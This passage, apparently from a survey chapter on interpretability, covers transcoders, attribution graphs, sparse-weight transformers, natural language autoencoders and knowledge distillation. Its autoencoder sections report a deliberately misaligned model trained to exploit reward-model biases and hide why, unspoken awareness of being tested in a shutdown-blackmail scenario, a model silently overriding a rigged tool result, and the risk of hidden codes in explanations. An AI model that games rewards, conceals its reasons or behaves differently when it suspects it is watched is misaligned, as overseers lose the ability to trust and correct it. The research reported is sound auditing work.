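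Researchers can also compute how strongly each token in the vocabulary would directly activate a feature, without running the model on any text. For one feature in GPT-2 small, the top-scoring tokens were "oglu", "owsky", "zyk", "chenko" and "kowski", which suggests that the feature responds mostly to Polish surnames.

Dunefsky and colleagues compared the readability of transcoder and sparse autoencoder features by inspecting 50 random features of each kind from Pythia-410M, a small open model. They looked at the texts that activated each feature most, without knowing which method had produced the feature. They judged 41 of the transcoder features and 38 of the autoencoder features interpretable. The difference is too small to favour either method, but the result suggests that imitating the MLP doesn't make the features harder to read.

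### Features that write to several layers

A per-layer transcoder may need a new "red bird" feature in every layer that adds something about red birds. Ameisen and colleagues, who work at Anthropic, used cross-layer transcoders instead, in which a feature takes its input at one layer and can contribute to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones:

aˡ = JumpReLU(Wˡ_enc · xˡ)

ŷˡ = Σₖ Wᵏ→ˡ_dec · aᵏ, for k = 1 to l

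JumpReLU sets every value below a threshold to zero and leaves the others unchanged. ŷˡ is the rebuilt MLP output at layer l, which now depends on features from layer l and every layer before it. The loss again has a reconstruction term and a sparsity penalty:

L = Σₗ ‖ŷˡ − yˡ‖² + λ · Σₗ Σᵢ tanh(c · ‖Wˡ_dec,i‖ · aˡᵢ)

Here Wˡ_dec,i is the list of feature i's decoder vectors, and c is a hyperparameter. The tanh function levels off at 1, so when a strongly active feature becomes stronger, the penalty barely increases. The penalty is therefore closer to a count of the active features than to a sum of their activations.

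If we replace all the MLPs with these reconstructions and keep the attention, we get a full replacement model. Ameisen and colleagues tested one on an 18-layer language model, with up to 10 million features. To leave out trivial cases, they chose prompts for which the original model predicted the next token correctly but with less than 80% confidence. The replacement model's top token matched the original's on 50% of these prompts. Errors build up because each layer of the replacement receives input that earlier layers have already distorted.

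Cross-layer transcoders can also leave out intermediate steps of a model's computation. Suppose one layer computes that a bird is a cardinal, and a later layer uses this to compute that males are red. A transcoder feature from before both steps could write directly to the later layer, and the explanation would then omit the cardinal step. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* demonstrates this in a toy model whose true computation is known, and finds that common sparsity penalties can encourage it. The paper also reports preliminary evidence that, in real language models, per-layer and cross-layer transcoders sometimes produce very different explanations of the same behaviour.

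### A graph for one prompt

A replacement model that disagrees with the original on half of these prompts can't explain the original's answer to all of them. Ameisen and colleagues therefore build a local replacement model for each prompt. They run the original model on the prompt and make two changes:

- They add an error term to each rebuilt MLP output, equal to the difference between the MLP's actual output and the reconstruction.
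- They fix the attention patterns, which determine how much each token draws on the others, and the divisors used for normalisation at the values they had in the original run.

The local replacement model then gives exactly the same output as the original for this prompt. The input to each feature is now a simple sum of contributions from earlier features, tokens and error terms, so we can draw the computation as a graph. Its nodes are the tokens, the active features, the error terms and the logits of likely next tokens. The edge from feature s to feature t has the weight

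A(s→t) = a_s · w(s→t)

where a_s is the activation of s and w(s→t) is the strength of the connection, added up over all direct paths. For two features at the same token, with per-layer transcoders and no path through attention, this is the calculation from the "red bird" example.

The error terms are whatever the transcoders fail to reproduce. Suppose that in that example only the red bird feature was active and the transcoder had no decoder bias, so its output was (1, 2, −2), while the MLP's real output was (1.2, 1.9, −2.5). The error term is then (0.2, −0.1, −0.5), and it changes the logit for "cardinal" by 0.2 − 0.1 − 0.25 = −0.15. We know the size of this effect but not its cause, because the error node has no incoming edges.

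An exact match with the original output is therefore no evidence that the graph is right. If a transcoder returned only zeros, the error terms would contain the MLP's whole output, and the local replacement model would still match perfectly. The graph is informative only to the extent that influence runs through features rather than error terms. It shows what information moved from "crest" to "northern", but not why attention moved it there, because the attention patterns are fixed.

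Even short prompts can produce graphs with millions of edges. Ameisen and colleagues prune them by keeping the nodes and edges that most influence the output, which typically removes about 90% of the nodes and loses about 20% of the explained behaviour. People then label the remaining features and group similar ones.

### Choosing "an" before "accountant"

*Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) uses such graphs to study whether language models prepare for words they haven't written yet. Given "Someone who handles financial records is", a model should continue with "an accountant". To choose "an" over "a", it needs some information about the next word.

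Under Hanna and Ameisen's definition, a model does latent planning when it has an internal representation of a future word that causes it to write both that word and a context that fits it. Being able to predict the future word from the model's activations isn't enough to show planning, because the model may not use that information.

They tested five Qwen-3 models, with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, on 458 descriptions of professions and objects, 105 of which called for "an". All the models usually produced "a" when it was correct. The two smallest never produced "an", and only the 14-billion-parameter model produced it in more than 80% of the cases that called for it.

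The researchers used per-layer transcoders with 163,840 features each. In the 14-billion-parameter model's graph for the accountant prompt, features for "accountant" were active before the model had written the article "an". These activated other features that raised the logit for "an".

To test this account, Hanna and Ameisen changed the features' activations. For a feature with decoder vector d, changing the activation from z to z* means adding (z* − z) · d to the real MLP's output. In the cardinal example, switching off the red bird feature adds −2 · (0.5, 1, −1) = (−1, −2, 2). The rest of the original model then runs as usual, so the test measures the teacher's response, not just the replacement's.

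- When a model had chosen the right article, they set the features for the planned word to zero. This lowered the probability of "an" where it was correct, and had almost no effect on the examples with "a".
- When a model had chosen the wrong article, they multiplied the features by 5. This greatly raised the probability of "an" where it was correct, even in the models with 4 and 8 billion parameters.

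Multiplying random features by 5 didn't help, so the result depends on which features are multiplied. To check whether the accountant features raise the logit for "an" directly, Hanna and Ameisen repeated the test while holding all other features fixed, which blocks indirect effects. The effects became much weaker, and boosting the accountant features now hurt as often as it helped. This supports the graph's intermediate step, in which the accountant features act through features for the article.

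This is better evidence of faithfulness than matching outputs, but it covers only one step of the computation. Little of the total influence in the graphs ran through the planning features. Hanna and Ameisen expected this, since much of the computation establishes that an article comes next, regardless of which one.

The planning also reached only a short distance ahead. For rhyming couplets, Hanna and Ameisen weakened the features for the original rhyme at the end of the first line and strengthened those for a different one. The larger models then ended the second line with the new rhyme up to about 40% of the time, so these features do influence the last word. But the new line did not clearly make that rhyme easier to complete than the original line did, although it should have if the models had also prepared the rest of the line for the new rhyme.

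### Transcoders and pruned neurons

Transcoders are useful only if their features explain more than the MLP's own neurons. In *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026) tested this by keeping only the most active neurons for each token, typically 32 to 128, and setting the rest to zero. They treated a neuron's positive and negative activations as separate features. The sparsified MLP is itself a kind of transcoder, but with far fewer features.

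Without further training, the pruned neurons were a poor replacement for the MLP. On Gemma 3 4B, an open model from Google, their squared error was larger than the total variance of the MLP's output, so they did worse than always predicting the average output. Shabalin and Piotrowski then trained one linear map per layer to correct the pruned output. With this correction, the model's output probabilities were closer to the original's, measured by KL divergence, than with transcoders, and the same was true for other models. The transcoders still reconstructed the MLP's output more accurately.

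Shabalin and Piotrowski conclude that pruned neurons give the more faithful replacement. But KL divergence only compares outputs, so strictly speaking, their result is about fidelity rather than faithfulness. The correction's training loss also included KL divergence. Braun and colleagues' results show how much such training can improve the match between outputs, so some of the neurons' advantage may come from the correction.

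Another measure, the replacement score, is the share of influence in a prompt's graph that runs through features rather than error terms. Google's Gemma Scope transcoders scored higher than pruned neurons at practical levels of sparsity, but transcoders that keep a fixed number of active features didn't.

Transcoders also represented specific concepts better than neurons did. Shabalin and Piotrowski chose 1,500 common word pairs, such as "social security", and found the single feature or neuron that best detected each pair. They then checked whether the text that activated it most strongly contained the pair. On Gemma 3 4B, the text contained the pair for 75.6% of the chosen transcoder features and 0.0% of the chosen neurons. On Qwen-3 4B the figures were 21.7% and 0.6%, and a transcoder trained with a simpler method reached 2.6%. The advantage therefore depends heavily on how the transcoder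 was trained.

The neurons' readability depended on how strongly they were active. When an automated judge saw examples of the strongest activations, it could tell two neurons apart about as well as two transcoder features. When the examples came from the whole range of activations, it did noticeably worse with the neurons.

The two approaches also overlap. Many transcoder features have encoder and decoder vectors that point in nearly the same directions as those of a single neuron. Shabalin and Piotrowski call these "neuron features" and counted them in 13 open transcoders for Gemma, Qwen and Llama models. The table shows the share of features that are neuron features at a layer two-thirds of the way through each of four Gemma 3 models.

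| Model size (parameters) | Share of all features | Share of feature activations |
|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 5.9% | 57.9% |
| 4 billion | 8.9% | 63.8% |
| 12 billion | 15.6% | 73.7% |
| 27 billion | 37.1% | 82.8% |

(A feature counts if the cosine similarity to one neuron is above 0.6 for both vectors.)

These shares depend on the layer and the threshold. At a threshold of 0.7, neuron features averaged 14% to 59% of active features over the second half of each model, and more than half in seven of the 13 transcoders. The share was 55% in the transcoders for Qwen-3 14B, which appear to be the ones used for the accountant graph. Some features in that graph may therefore be close copies of single neurons. The intervention results would still hold, but the transcoder wouldn't have been needed to find those features.

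The remaining features may describe the transcoder more than the teacher. One way to test this is to compare Jacobians, matrices that describe how a layer's output responds to small changes in its input. In one layer of Gemma 3 4B, the cosine similarity between the transcoder's Jacobian and the MLP's was about 0.3. The neuron features alone reached the same value, while all the others together reached only about 0.05. Comparing how the two layers respond to changes is closer to a test of faithfulness than comparing only their outputs, but Jacobians cover only very small changes.

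Shabalin and Piotrowski also trained transcoders twice from different random starting weights to see which features appeared both times. With 32,000 features, about 9,800 did, and 7,600 of these were neuron features. In a transcoder with 262,000 features and the JumpReLU function, about 67,000 did, but only 13,000 were neuron features. Most of the stable features in the larger transcoder must therefore represent something else, which they leave unexplained. This weakens their broader claim that only neuron features correspond reliably to something in the MLP.

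Other features usefully combine a few neurons. When Gemma 3 4B translated the Russian word for "red", three neurons in one layer were active, and each also responded to unrelated things. The transcoder had features that mixed two to four neurons and responded specifically to red. A transcoder should do this if superposition is the problem, but this is a single case.

The comparison covers dense models of up to 27 billion parameters and measures readability automatically. It supports using pruned neurons as a baseline, especially in later layers, where neuron features are most common. Transcoders still work better for narrow concepts such as word pairs. *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ladner and Althoff, 2026) adds formal bounds on how far such replacements can differ from the original layers.

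### Models with sparse weights

Transcoders have sparse features, but the connections between those features aren't sparse. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI instead trained transformers in which most weights are zero, so each neuron has only a few connections. After every training step, they kept the largest weights in each matrix and set the rest to zero. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero.

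They trained the models on Python code and tested them on 20 simple tasks, such as closing a string with the right kind of quotation mark. For each task, they searched for the smallest circuit, a set of neurons and other units, that could still do the task when they held every other unit at its average activation. At the same task performance, these circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary, dense models that predicted code equally well.

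The circuit for closing strings has 12 units and 9 connections. An early MLP has one neuron that responds to any opening quotation mark and another that is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. Later, an attention head uses the first signal to find the opening mark and copies the second to the end of the string, where it raises the logit of the matching mark. The circuit alone does the task almost perfectly, and the full model fails at the task when just those units are removed. These results are much stronger evidence than fidelity alone because they show that the units are both sufficient and necessary for the task.

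Gao and colleagues also tested a prediction based on another circuit, which detects whether a list is nested by averaging a signal for opening brackets over all the tokens so far. One bracket contributes 1/10 to the average after 10 tokens but only 1/40 after 40, so the model should fail on long lists. Both the model and dense models of similar ability failed on them.

Weights outside such circuits may also be readable. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) looked at nonzero weights with a large effect on the model's predictions. An automated method found descriptions that held up on new text for up to 20–30% of these weights in sparse models, but only 0–3% in dense ones.

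But a weight-sparse transformer, like the interpretable CNNs, is a new model, so it can't by itself explain one already in use. Gao and colleagues say these models are extremely inefficient to train and run, and still difficult to keep interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights.

They therefore tried connecting a sparse model to an existing dense one with bridges. Before every attention step and every MLP, an encoder E translates the dense model's activations h into the sparse model's activations s, and a decoder D translates them back. The encoder is a linear map that keeps only the largest values, and the decoder is purely linear. The dense model is the teacher, and the sparse model trains alongside the bridges with three kinds of loss:

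- the ordinary loss for predicting the next token,
- a reconstruction loss in both directions, which is small when E(h) is close to s and D(s) is close to h,
- the KL divergence between the dense model's output and that of hybrid runs, which start in one model, cross a bridge and finish in the other.

Each bridge is effectively a sparse autoencoder whose code has to match the activations of a working sparse model. An ordinary sparse autoencoder produces a list of features but doesn't show how the teacher computes one from another. With a bridge, the sparse model's weights provide a possible version of that computation, which can be followed because the model has few connections.

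The hybrid runs push the sparse model to compute what the dense model does at every stage, not just reach the same answer. But each run crosses between the models at only one place, so a close match doesn't prove that they share a mechanism. As with the accountant features, researchers can test for one by changing a unit in the sparse model, translating the change through the bridge, and checking whether the dense model responds as the sparse circuit predicts. Gao and colleagues describe their results with bridges as preliminary.

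## Can an autoencoder explain a language model's activations in sentences?

With sparse autoencoders and transcoders, people have to name the features afterwards. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) avoids this step by using English text as the autoencoder's code. One language model, the verbalizer, turns an activation into a short description. A second, the reconstructor, rebuilds the activation from the description alone. The researchers, who work at Anthropic, tested the method on the company's Claude models. Chalnev independently developed a similar method at about the same time.

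### From an activation to text and back

Suppose a language model, the teacher, has just read "The red bird with the crest is a northern". At the last token, one of its middle-to-late layers has the activation h, a long list of numbers. The round trip has three steps:

1. The verbalizer, which starts as a copy of the teacher, receives a fixed prompt asking it to describe a vector. At one position in the prompt, a rescaled h takes the place of the usual token embedding.
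2. The verbalizer writes an explanation z of four or five snippets, such as "field guide to birds" or "a species name must come next". It never sees the original sentence.
3. The reconstructor, which starts as a copy of the teacher's layers up to the one that produced h, reads z. A learned linear map then turns its final activation into the reconstruction ĥ.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues measure success by the fraction of variance explained (FVE):

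FVE = 1 − E‖h − ĥ‖² / E‖h − h̄‖²

Here h̄ is the average activation. Always returning the average gives an FVE of 0, and perfect reconstruction gives 1. If the average has an error of 0.5 and the reconstructions have an error of 0.15, the FVE is 0.7.

This is distillation of a hidden state. Romero and colleagues also trained a student to match a teacher's hidden features, but they then distilled the teacher's outputs too. A natural language autoencoder is never trained on its teacher's outputs and can't replace the teacher. As with sparse autoencoders, good reconstruction therefore doesn't guarantee that ĥ preserves the teacher's predictions.

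### Keeping the text readable

The reconstruction loss doesn't require z to be readable or true. Training was also unstable when both models started as plain copies of the teacher. The verbalizer had never received such activations as input, so it wrote nonsense.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues began with supervised training. They gave Claude Opus 4.5 texts cut off at random points and asked it to list the features a language model would probably use to predict what comes next. The verbalizer learned to write these lists from the teacher's activations, and the reconstructor learned to produce the activations from the lists. This gave an FVE of about 0.3 to 0.4. Opus 4.5 had no access to the activations, so its lists are guesses based on the text, and the researchers acknowledge that the lists introduce unknown biases.

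In the second stage, both models learn to reduce the reconstruction error. The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression. A gradient can't pass back through the verbalizer's choice of words, so the verbalizer learns by reinforcement learning, with the negative logarithm of the reconstruction error as its reward. Suppose it writes two explanations of the same activation. The first is about red birds and gives an error of 0.2, and the second is about travelling north and gives an error of 0.5. The rewards are 1.6 and 0.7, so training makes explanations like the first more likely.

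A penalty, β · KL(verbalizer ‖ initial verbalizer), keeps the text close to the style of the first stage. It resembles the KL term of a VAE, but with the initial verbalizer's distribution in place of the standard normal. In early runs without the supervised stage, the text sometimes became garbled while the FVE rose. The finished autoencoders for Claude Haiku 3.5, Haiku 4.5 and Opus 4.6 reached an FVE of 0.6 to 0.8.

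### Changing the text to change the output

Braun and colleagues put reconstructed activations back into GPT-2 and measured how much its predictions worsened. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues edited the explanations first and checked whether the model's output changed to match the edits.

They gave Opus 4.6 the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", which it normally follows with a line ending in "rabbit". At the line break, the explanation already mentioned a rabbit. The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese", and rebuilt an activation from each version of the text. They then added the difference Δ to the real activation:

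h → h + α‖h‖ · Δ/‖Δ‖

When α was at least 0.5, the "rabbit" endings disappeared. The edit succeeded about half the time, and "mouse" and "house" were about equally common. But when the researchers replaced the entire activation with the one rebuilt from the edited text, Opus 4.6's output didn't change. The same replacement consistently produced "mouse" in Haiku 3.5, where the autoencoder was trained at the layer in which earlier work had located the planning. In Opus 4.6, the plan may matter more at another layer or extend over several tokens, or the reconstruction may have lost it.

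Adding a "mouse" direction might also make the model write "mouse" regardless of what it had planned. A second experiment addresses this problem. Opus 4.6 was asked for an odd number but given a formula that rewarded even ones. It almost always gave an even number without mentioning the reward. Changing "rewarded" to "penalized" in the explanation and adding the resulting difference produced more odd numbers than adding a random vector. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues take this as evidence that the explanation captures a belief that influences the choice of number. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, Šekrst and Geld (2026) suggest a weaker reading, that the added vector acts like a new instruction in the prompt. The behaviour was also fragile, and the researchers couldn't reproduce it through Anthropic's public interface.

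These experiments show that the reconstructor can translate text into a direction that affects the model. They don't measure how well the model predicts text when an unedited reconstruction replaces the original activation.

### Finding causes that nobody had suggested

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also tested whether explanations contained information that the researchers knew from the context, such as a user's occupation. Scores on all five tests improved during training for all three Claude models, though sometimes only slightly, as when the Opus 4.6 autoencoder went from 83% to 86% on the classification test. That autoencoder had the lowest FVE of the three but the best scores on four of the five tests, so FVE is a poor guide for comparing autoencoders of different models. The results show that explanations become more informative with training, but not that we need activations to get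 this information, since a language model that read the original text would probably do well on all five tests.

The case studies are better evidence for the method, because in each one the explanations suggested a hypothesis that other evidence supported. Early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian or another language. Explanations mentioned the language well before the model used it, in one case even before the word "vodka", the most obvious cue. The researchers therefore suspected faulty training data and found English translations of foreign prompts paired with answers still in the original language. In another case, a rigged tool returned 492 for a sum, and Opus 4.6 reported the correct answer, 491, without mentioning the conflict. The explanations suggested that the model had worked out the answer beforehand, and a graph of sparse features supported this.

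The auditing benchmark tests this use more systematically. Researchers deliberately misaligned a version of Haiku 3.5. They first trained it on documents about an invented Oxford study that listed 52 biases of reward models, the systems that score a language model's answers during training. They then trained it to exploit 47 of these biases, for example by adding chocolate to recipes, and to conceal the reason. An auditing agent based on Claude Sonnet 4.6 had to discover that the misaligned model knew it was exploiting such biases.

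Without access to the training data, agents with the autoencoder succeeded 12% to 15% of the time, according to Anthropic's announcement, *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026). Agents without it succeeded less than 3% of the time, even with other interpretability tools, such as a sparse autoencoder trained at the same layer. The autoencoder also helped agents that could search all the training data, but it gave no benefit to those that could search only the pretraining texts, because they found the Oxford documents almost immediately. It also didn't help agents identify significantly more of the individual biases.

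The verbalizer in this test started as a copy of the misaligned model, so it had already learned about the Oxford study. When an explanation named the study, the information could have come from the verbalizer's weights instead of the activation. Such an explanation is still useful to an auditor who wants to find out what the model learned, but it is weaker evidence of what the activation contains. The researchers had also changed the grading rules to give more credit for evidence from inside the model, which may favour the autoencoder.

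### Unspoken awareness of being tested

A model that recognizes a safety test may behave better than it would in real use. In one simulation, Opus 4.6 had the chance to blackmail an engineer to avoid being shut down. It declined without mentioning a test, but the autoencoder's explanations of its activations included "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me".

To measure this, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues took 50 random tokens from each response and counted the transcript as "aware" if an automated grader found test awareness in the explanation of at least one token. More than 5% of transcripts counted as aware on 10 of 16 evaluations. On seven of those ten, the model never mentioned being tested. Anthropic reports 26% for SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming problems, and less than 1% for ordinary conversations on claude.ai.

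The 26% is the share of problems with at least one flagged explanation. If the flags were independent, flagging only about 0.6% of explanations would produce that figure. Coding sessions are also a closer comparison to the benchmark than ordinary conversations. Among 50 internal sessions with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, the grader flagged two, or 4%, and both were about designing evaluations. The gap between 26% and 4% is still large, so the measure clearly separates the benchmark from ordinary programming.

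It is less clear what this measure detects. For SWE-bench, the grader counted an explanation as showing awareness of being tested if it described the text as "consistent with swebench task format". A model can recognize a familiar format without inferring that someone is testing it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore tried two interventions. They steered the model's activations towards or away from a representation of being tested, and the measure moved in the expected direction on all six evaluations. They also rewrote the prompts of eleven evaluations to seem more realistic, and the measure fell or stayed the same, although several differences were within the noise.

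Šekrst and Geld object that a representation of artificial-sounding prompts or benchmark formatting would respond in the same way. The measure can also miss awareness of being tested. On the blackmail test, it was lower than the share of responses that openly mentioned a test, and even explanations for tokens right next to such a mention didn't reflect that awareness. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recommend using the measure only to compare evaluations or conditions, since it doesn't give the probability that the model believes it is being tested.

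### When a false explanation works

Šekrst and Geld's main objection is that good reconstruction shows that an explanation identifies an activation, but not that it describes the activation truthfully. For example, a verbalizer might write "a cardinal at a feeder" whenever the input text is about garden birds, whether or not the text mentions a feeder. The reconstructor can learn that "feeder" means garden birds and rebuild the activation accurately from a false statement.

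The explanations contain many false statements. For example, when the text was about Korean history, one explanation named a historical source that the text didn't mention. For Opus 4.6, statements about a text's theme were more often correct than specific details, and statements that recurred across several tokens were more reliable. Deleting a true statement usually harmed the reconstruction more than deleting a false one, but the difference was too noisy to identify which individual statements were false. These checks cover only statements about the text, which anyone can compare with the original, and statements about the model's reasoning are much harder to check.

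The two models might also develop a private code, in which the wording carries information that a human reader can't see. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues paraphrased the explanations, translated them into French or shuffled the snippets, FVE fell only slightly. This is good evidence against a code that depends on exact wording or order. But a paraphrase of "a cardinal at a feeder" still mentions the feeder, so the test can't rule out that the models use false statements as signals.

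Denamganaï (2026), in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, tested the objection on a released autoencoder by using its reconstructor to choose between the verbalizer's explanation of an activation and a rival explanation. When the rival came from a different conversation, the reconstructor chose the correct explanation in all 320 comparisons. When the rival was the same explanation with one claim changed to something absent from the conversation, it chose the original only 60.2% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The standard error was 6.7 points, so the result is compatible with either guessing or a modest ability to tell the two apart. Denamganaï also assumed that the original explanations were true. If some were false, they would be harder to distinguish from the altered versions.

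### Results on other models

*Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (2026) repeated the training on Qwen, Gemma and Apertus models and reached an FVE of about 0.75, similar to that of the autoencoders Anthropic released. The reconstruction results were thus reproduced outside Anthropic. False or unsupported statements increased as reconstruction improved, with correlations of 0.78, 0.96 and 0.90 for the three models, whereas Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had found a roughly constant rate of false statements. Both quantities rose over the same training runs, so the correlations don't show that better reconstruction causes more false statements. The explanations also contained more relevant information as training went on.

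False statements may be avoidable. The LessWrong post *fixing rewards for nla to reduce confabulation* describes a test on Qwen 3.6-27B in which most names in the explanations were wrong. Adding a reward for names that appeared in the text made the explanations more accurate without losing the information needed for reconstruction. But the reward only checks for exact matches, so it can't correct a false statement about the model's reasoning.

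Another concern is that the verbalizer may simply reconstruct the text the model is reading. Researchers can test this with models trained to hint at a secret word without ever using it. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) took verbalizers trained on four ordinary models and applied them to twelve secret-word versions of those models. Without further training, the verbalizers named the secret word at 14% to 27% of positions. They can't have copied the word from the text, but they might have guessed it from the hints. In *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026) subtracted the ordinary model's activations from those of the secret-word model, and the explanations of the difference revealed the word for most models. If both models read the same text, the subtraction removes much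 of the hints' contribution, so guessing is a less likely explanation.

An autoencoder can miss information depending on which layer it reads. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), an autoencoder trained on layer 24 revealed six secret words more reliably when given activations from an earlier layer. A version that read 28 layers at once picked up more of the information from earlier layers and did about as well or better on the other tests. In the auditing benchmark, too, autoencoders trained on a later layer mentioned individual biases but not the idea of reward-model bias that connected them.

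The computation required limits how much of a model's activity anyone can read this way. For Gemma-3-27B, the reinforcement learning took a day and a half on 16 H100 processors. Each explanation is about 500 tokens long, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider it impractical to explain every token of a transcript longer than about ten thousand tokens. Auditors of longer transcripts have to choose which parts to examine and may miss important tokens.

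## Does a student that copies the outputs also copy the reasons?

A student can match its teacher's outputs for the wrong reasons, just as a false sentence can be enough to rebuild an activation. Let x₁ measure how clearly the crest shows in a picture of a cardinal, and x₂ how clearly the feeder shows. The teacher's score for "cardinal" is 2·x₁, which depends only on the crest, and the student's is 2·x₂, which depends only on the feeder. The scores match on all the available pictures because x₁ = x₂ in each of them.

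| Picture | x₁ | x₂ | Teacher's score | Student's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Available | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Available | 3 | 3 | 6 | 6 |
| New, crest but no feeder | 3 | 0 | 6 | 0 |
| New, feeder but hidden crest | 0 | 3 | 0 | 6 |

On the available pictures, the student's fidelity is perfect and its explanation is wrong. Setting some of them aside as a test set doesn't help, because x₁ = x₂ there too. Nor do the pictures favour 2·x₂ in particular. Every student of the form a·x₁ + (2 − a)·x₂ fits them perfectly, and on a new picture the teacher's score exceeds the student's by

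(2 − a) · (x₁ − x₂)

If x₁ = x₂ in every picture, this gap is zero for every a, however many pictures we collect. A single picture with a crest and no feeder is enough to determine the value of a.

A few such pictures are easy to miss in a large test set. If x₁ and x₂ differ in 1% of the pictures, the student still matches the teacher on the other 99%. It is better to measure fidelity separately on the pictures that distinguish the possible reasons, but this requires someone to think of feeders as a possible reason first.

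### Students that don't match the outputs

In practice, students often don't copy their teachers' outputs perfectly. *Does Knowledge Distillation Really Work?* tested self-distillation, a favourable case because the student has the same architecture as the teacher and could in principle learn identical weights. With ResNet-20, a fairly small image network, the student and teacher predicted the same class for only about 77% of the CIFAR-100 test pictures. On handwritten digits, with a much simpler network and enough examples, agreement exceeded 99%.

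One possible cause, listed in the table, is that the training inputs aren't enough to tell good copies from bad ones. The researchers tried many ways of adding variety to the pictures. In a test with five networks as a joint teacher, the best of these gave 86% agreement. Ordinary crops and flips gave 84.5% at the same temperature, so the extra variety helped only slightly.

The other possible cause is that training fails to find a good copy. Even on the pictures it trained on, the ResNet-20 student agreed with its teacher only 79% of the time after 300 passes through the data, and 83% after 5,000. The researchers then started the student from a mixture of random weights and the teacher's final weights. With 25% of the teacher's weights, the student still ended up far from the teacher. With 37.5%, agreement reached nearly 100%, which shows that a matching student exists but ordinary training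 doesn't find it.

Reducing one of these two causes can make the other worse. Pictures without feeders would help rule out the wrong student, but adding inputs the teacher never trained on also makes the teacher harder to match. A linear student avoids this difficulty because it is easy to fit by least squares, but it may be too simple to match the teacher at all.

Agreement also needs a baseline, because two models that are right on 75% and 95% of inputs must agree on at least 70%, even if neither learned from the other. The researchers therefore distilled more students from an independent teacher. These students often agreed with the original teacher nearly as well as its own students did. Much of the agreement therefore came from both models being right. Fidelity scores for explanations need the same comparison.

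Language models can also copy a teacher's written reasoning. *On the Generalization vs Fidelity Paradox in Knowledge Distillation* compared the wording of teachers' and students' responses, including answers to mathematical problems, and found that the wording was more alike after distillation than after ordinary fine-tuning. But a written solution is still an output, so the student can learn to write the same steps without computing the answer in the same way.

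### Passing on saliency maps

Saliency maps allow a more direct comparison. A method that changes x₁ and x₂ separately will attribute the teacher's score to the crest and the student's to the feeder, even when their scores for a picture agree. In *Learning Interpretation with Explainable Knowledge Distillation*, Alharbi, Vu and Thai (2021) compared teacher and student using SHAP, which divides a prediction's score among the parts of the input. They found that after ordinary distillation, the student's maps could differ from the teacher's.

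Their own method, XDistillation, uses a convolutional autoencoder to pass the maps on:

1. Compute the teacher's SHAP map for each training picture.
2. Simplify the maps. Most of the values are zero and the rest are scattered over three colour channels, which the autoencoder couldn't learn to reproduce. Alharbi and colleagues therefore divided each picture into about 19 patches and added up the values in each patch.
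3. Train the autoencoder to produce the simplified map from the picture. As in Zhang and colleagues' explainer, the target isn't the input itself.
4. Freeze the autoencoder and join its output to the features of a small convolutional network. Train that network and a final classifier on the human labels and the teacher's outputs.

A penalty on the classifier's weights is meant to make it rely less on the ordinary features and more on the predicted map. The table compares the result with ordinary distillation on CIFAR-10, where the teacher's accuracy was 93.8%.

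| | Ordinary distillation | XDistillation |
|---|---|---|
| Student's accuracy | 90.2% | 90.9% |
| Parameters | 2.8 million | 3.5 million |
| Squared difference from teacher, SHAP maps | 0.027 | 0.026 |
| Overlap with teacher, SHAP maps | 68.3% | 70.5% |
| Overlap with teacher, Grad-CAM maps | 56.1% | 62.0% |
| Overlap with teacher, LIME maps | 50.1% | 54.4% |

(Overlap is a normalised count of important patches to which both models' maps give the same sign.)

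The gains are small, and the XDistillation student has 27% more parameters. Alharbi and colleagues don't compare it with an ordinary student of the same size, so we can't tell how much of the gain in accuracy comes from the maps.

A test with 30 people gave a clearer result. Each person saw heatmaps showing how each model's score changed when part of a picture was hidden, then chose the two models that seemed most alike. Eighteen paired the teacher with the XDistillation student, compared with about ten expected from guessing. Five paired the two students.

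Still, no term in the student's loss compares the student's own map with the teacher's. The classifier receives the predicted map as extra features and can use them in any way that improves its answers. For example, it might use the map as a rough outline of the object and identify the object from its colour. In *Improving Knowledge Distillation with Teacher's Explanation*, Chowdhury, Liang and colleagues (2023) instead built a teacher that explains itself, because they consider post-hoc attributions too specific to single examples for a student to learn from.

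Even identical maps wouldn't show that the student has the same reasons as the teacher, because a map shows which parts of a picture matter but not how the network uses them. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) gives an example in which the maps for "Siberian husky" and "transverse flute" look essentially the same for one picture of a dog.

Distillation can also affect how well saliency methods work on the student. In *Evaluating the Quality of Saliency Maps for Distilled Convolutional Neural Networks*, Wilfling, Valdenegro-Toro and Zullich (2024) distilled a ResNet-50 into a network a tenth of its size, using 50 classes of photographs. They then scored maps from Grad-CAM and three of its variants by deleting pixels to see whether the ones a map marked as important mattered to the model, and by checking whether the marked pixels lay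 on the object.

Among the students, those trained on human labels alone had the best maps, while those trained on a mixture of labels and the teacher's outputs generally had worse ones. The teacher's maps beat the students' on three of the four measures but did poorly on the fourth. However, the students trained only on the teacher's outputs were the most accurate, at up to 84.4% compared with the teacher's 81.5%.

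Wilfling and colleagues did not compare a student's maps with the teacher's, and they tested only one pair of architectures on one dataset. Their results suggest that Grad-CAM may explain a distilled student less well, which is a reason to read such maps with caution. The results don't show whether the student copies the teacher's reasons, because two models can each have good maps and rely on different things.

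### Counting visual concepts

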